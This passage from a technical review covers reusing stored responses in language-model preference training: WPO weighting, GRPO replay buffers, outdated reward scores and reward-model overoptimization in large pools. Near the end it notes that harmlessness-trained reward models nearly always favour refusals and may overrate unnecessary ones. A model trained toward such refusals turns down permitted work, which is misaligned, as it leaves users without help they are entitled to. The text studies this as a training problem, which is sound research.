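where $m$ is the usual DPO margin. The raw probabilities of long responses are tiny and vary enormously, so the published weight is an average per token:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples itself, which keeps the weights of its own responses close to one. If the three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.54. The first token then contributes a factor of 1.30, and the last contributes 0.19. The updates treat the weights as constants.

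Zhou and colleagues first trained on pairs that other models had written. WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B. When the pairs included the model's own responses, the gains over DPO were 1.6 points for Llama and 4.1 for Mistral. However, when trained on the other models' pairs, Llama scored lower with WPO (72.0%) than with DPO (74.7%) on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

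WPO's weight leaves out how likely the pair was under the model that wrote it, so it is not an importance ratio. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the weight is a correct adjustment only if the original model chose uniformly among all responses. Averaging the weight per token weakens the adjustment further. If every token's probability rises by 1%, the weight changes by about 1% regardless of the response's length, whereas the true ratio for 200 tokens changes by a factor of 7.3.

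Ackermann and colleagues' own tests are closer to using intermediate responses, because the starting version of the model being trained generated the pairs. WPO beat DPO by 1.0 to 3.3 points in three of four summarisation settings but did worse in both chatbot settings. Most of these results come from single runs, so they suggest only that WPO helps less with a model's own earlier responses than with another model's.

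### Fresh pairs and stored pairs

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues cited several papers, including one by Tajwar and colleagues, to support the view that training on the current model's responses usually works better than training on stored ones. Song and colleagues analysed the value of online data in terms of coverage the same year. In Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, however, fresh pairs were better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stored pairs from other models were slightly better for Mistral-7B, and a mixture was best for both. They attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker starting point, which made its own responses poor examples.

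Pan and colleagues' experiments support that explanation. They gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as judged by a reward model, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. On the UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whatever the quality of the rejected response.

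They then replaced some of the stored rejected responses with fresh ones from the model. A 10% share of fresh data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. With good chosen responses, however, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

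Zhou and colleagues also found that being likely under the current model matters more for the rejected response than for the chosen one. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. A good chosen response can thus come from elsewhere, but the rejected response, which can be of almost any quality, should be something the model might still write.

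Reusing a pair of old responses at many preference weights is complicated because the preferred response can change with the weight. Suppose an early model wrote A and C, and the current model still writes A when asked to be helpful but never when asked to be cautious. At a helpfulness weight of 0.9, A is a good chosen response. At 0.1, A becomes the rejected response. The model already avoids A at that weight, so lowering A's probability further teaches it little and risks squeezing, in which probability shifts to the responses the model already favors. A trainer could keep the pair at 0.9 and, at 0.1, pair C with a lower-scoring response from the current model.

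### How replay methods limit age

Reinforcement learning of language models still makes little use of old data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found off-policy training with a separate value network largely unexplored. However, several recent methods add a replay buffer to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

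#### A short queue of recent answers

In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep a first-in-first-out buffer of 256 or 512 questions, each with its eight answers, their advantages and the probabilities the model gave them when it generated them. They leave out questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. Each training step uses 512 questions, half taken from the buffer and half given newly generated answers. Up to 256 questions enter the buffer at each step, so a question typically stays for only a few steps. The importance ratio uses the stored probabilities, so it compares the current model with the version that generated the answer.

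Replay cut the time per step by 11–13%. Sun and colleagues report a 23–62% saving in the total time needed to match ordinary GRPO, but that also includes the effect of choosing questions of moderate difficulty. Choosing them requires generating answers to 256 reference questions every second step, which offsets half of the generation that replay saves. Among runs that all used this selection, adding replay saved about 20% of the time with no loss of accuracy.

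#### Correct answers from a finished run

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps, had the trained model answer every question 64 times, and saved its correct answers to questions it solved at least twice. They then restarted training from the original model, using 16 new answers and two saved ones for each question. The saved answers remained available throughout the second run.

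Replayed answers let the model learn from hard questions. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but adding two correct replayed answers gives those an advantage of 2.83 and the wrong ones −0.35. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the second run matched the first run's best accuracy of 38.2% after 135 steps instead of 380, and its own best was 39.9%. It also did better on AIME 2025, gaining 2.5 points to reach 22.3%, and on AMC 2023, gaining 5.2 points to reach 82.2%. Adding failed answers to the pool brought no further improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training for old ones to be informative.

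The comparison leaves out the compute used for the first run and for generating 64 answers per question, so RLEP saves compute only if a trainer already has a finished run. Its published importance ratio treats the replayed answers as if the second run's latest model had written them, so it does not correct for the gap between the two runs. Such a large gap probably did no harm because the replayed answers come from a better model than the one in training, whereas an intermediate response more often comes from a worse one.

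#### An age limit with priorities

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual answers and delete each one after ten training steps. Every batch keeps all its fresh answers and adds half as many old ones, drawn with probability proportional to $\sqrt{|A|}$, where $A$ is the answer's advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it is 2.65 times as likely to be drawn as any of the wrong ones.

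They tested different age limits on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with one run for each. The scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Age limit | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 8 or 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75 | 27.64 |
| 1 step | 16.49 | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 16.58 | 32.35 |
| 60 steps | 15.28 | 26.66 |

With a limit of 60 steps, replay was worse than no replay on both measures. Clipping affected only 0.88% of the ratios for replayed data and 0.06% of those for fresh data. Evidently, small changes at each token can add up to a harmful difference without triggering clipping.

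In the main comparison, with three runs per method, the full method raised average accuracy by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 points at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 1.66-point gain is uncertain because the replay runs had a standard deviation of 2.25 points. A simpler form of replay, which drew old and fresh answers from a single pool, did worse than no replay at 4 billion parameters. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain from the full method. The full method also doesn't reduce the number of fresh answers generated, because each batch has the usual number plus extra answers to train on. When Yoo and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter models after the same number of training tokens, replay led by 0.75 points in average accuracy.

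Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are biased, partly because a stored answer keeps the advantage it had when the model wrote it. For example, a stored correct answer might have an advantage of 2.65, when a correct answer would get only 0.58 if the model now answers the same question correctly six times in eight.

#### Other ways to handle age

| Method | What it keeps | For how long | Share of each batch |
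|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | All eight answers to questions with mixed results | Until 256 or 512 newer questions replace them | Half |
| Zhang and colleagues (RLEP) | Correct answers from an earlier, finished run | The whole run | 2 in 18 |
| Yoo and colleagues | Single answers from groups with mixed results | 10 steps | One third |

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer that gradually lowers an answer's priority as it ages, rather than applying a fixed limit. On FrozenLake, a simple navigation game, adding an importance-sampling correction raised the best score only from 0.266 to 0.281. However, the corrected version was the only one that ended training at its best score.

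*Le Critique* (2026) replays earlier responses only to train a value network, which predicts rewards, and discards each response after about two uses. The language model never trains on the replayed responses, so errors caused by their age can affect it only through the value network's predictions.

In asynchronous systems, responses age even without deliberate replay. These systems save time by generating responses while the model trains, so a long response can begin under one version of the model and end under another. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes how much a response ages during generation from how much it ages while waiting in a queue. In tests with Qwen3-8B, allowing older responses slowed early learning. *ReFlow* (2026), which adds replay to such a system, reports that old samples can make updates less noisy but that replay alone does not guarantee better training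 overall.

#### What these results leave open about trade-offs

All three methods in the table use a single reward, and almost all their tests are in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The results therefore show how the age of responses affects training, but not which trade-offs a trainer could recover from old responses. RLEP's rule of keeping successes has no direct equivalent when A, B and C are each the best response for some users. A trainer would also have to recalculate Yoo and colleagues' priorities for each weighting, because C scores 0.15 below the average of the four responses at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and 0.20 above it at 0.1.

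An age limit might even remove the most useful responses. If training has made a model less cautious at every weighting, its old cautious answers would restore the missing end of the range, and they also differ most from what it now writes. RLEP suggests that a small, permanent pool of good answers can work alongside fresh ones, but nobody appears to have tested this with preference weights.

### Scores that go out of date

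Stored rewards can also become outdated if the trainer updates the reward model. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in simulated control tasks where several teachers each judge behaviour by their own priorities. LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher and stores every step in a shared replay buffer. After each update to the reward models, it rescores the whole buffer so training never mixes old and new rewards. It outperformed methods that merged the teachers' feedback into one reward, although that comparison does not isolate the effect of rescoring.

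Rescoring a language model's response takes one pass of the reward model, which takes much less compute than generating a new response. Rescoring matters most when a pair combines responses from different times. Reward models have no fixed zero point, so a new reward model's scores might all be 0.3 higher than the old one's, and a fresh response could then beat a better old one that still has its original score. Rescoring is enough only if the response stays the same. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits a software agent's stored actions to remove unnecessary steps, then runs the edited sequence again to find its reward.

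The newest reward model is not always the best judge of an old response. Ackermann and colleagues start from the opposite problem. A reward model usually learns from responses by the starting model, then becomes less accurate as training moves the language model away from them. Scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Their method retrains the reward model on the same human labels, with each pair weighted by

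$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\; \pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting model. The retrained reward model should be more accurate on what the language model writes now, and possibly less accurate on what it wrote at first. A trainer who rescored an old store with it could make some of the scores worse.

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, one round of retraining raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 71.4%, and a second round raised it to 73.6%. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. The importance weights may explain only a small part of this improvement. Because the ratios behind the weights vary so much, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 53 into 1.004. The method also changes the reference model that limits how far the language model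 can drift. In a single-run ablation, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, changing only the reference model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% with one round of retraining and 71.7% with two.

### High scores in a large store

A large store also makes it easier to select a response for the wrong reason. A score is the sum of a response's true quality and the reward model's error, so the highest scorer is likely to be both good and overrated. The table assumes that true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The last column also assumes that one response in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the reward model to score it as excellent.

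| Responses in the pool | Average top score | Its true quality | Its error | Chance that the pool contains a flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 63% |

With ordinary scoring errors, choosing from a larger pool still gives a better response, although its score is more inflated. The rare flaw is more dangerous because, while it hardly matters among four responses, a pool of 1,000 will probably contain at least one such response, which may well have the highest score. Choosing the lowest-scoring response has the same problem, since that response is often underrated. This may be one reason why Xiao and colleagues got worse results when they rejected the lowest-scoring of many responses.

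Relabelling responses with different preference weights gives scoring errors more chances to affect training. A response whose harmlessness score is too high may look mediocre at the requested weights but rank first in the pool when harmlessness counts most. A trainer who looks for the weighting that best suits each response would then label this one a good example of caution. If the store permanently keeps the top response at each weighting, an overrated response can stay there throughout training.

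A second reward model can reveal some of these errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the top response among 1,000 should score about 2.90 on the second model, on the same scale, instead of 3.62. The score would fall much further for a response with a flaw that only the first model misses. The second model can't reveal errors that both models make. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained only on harmlessness data nearly always favoured refusals, so a second model of that kind would probably also overrate an unnecessary refusal.
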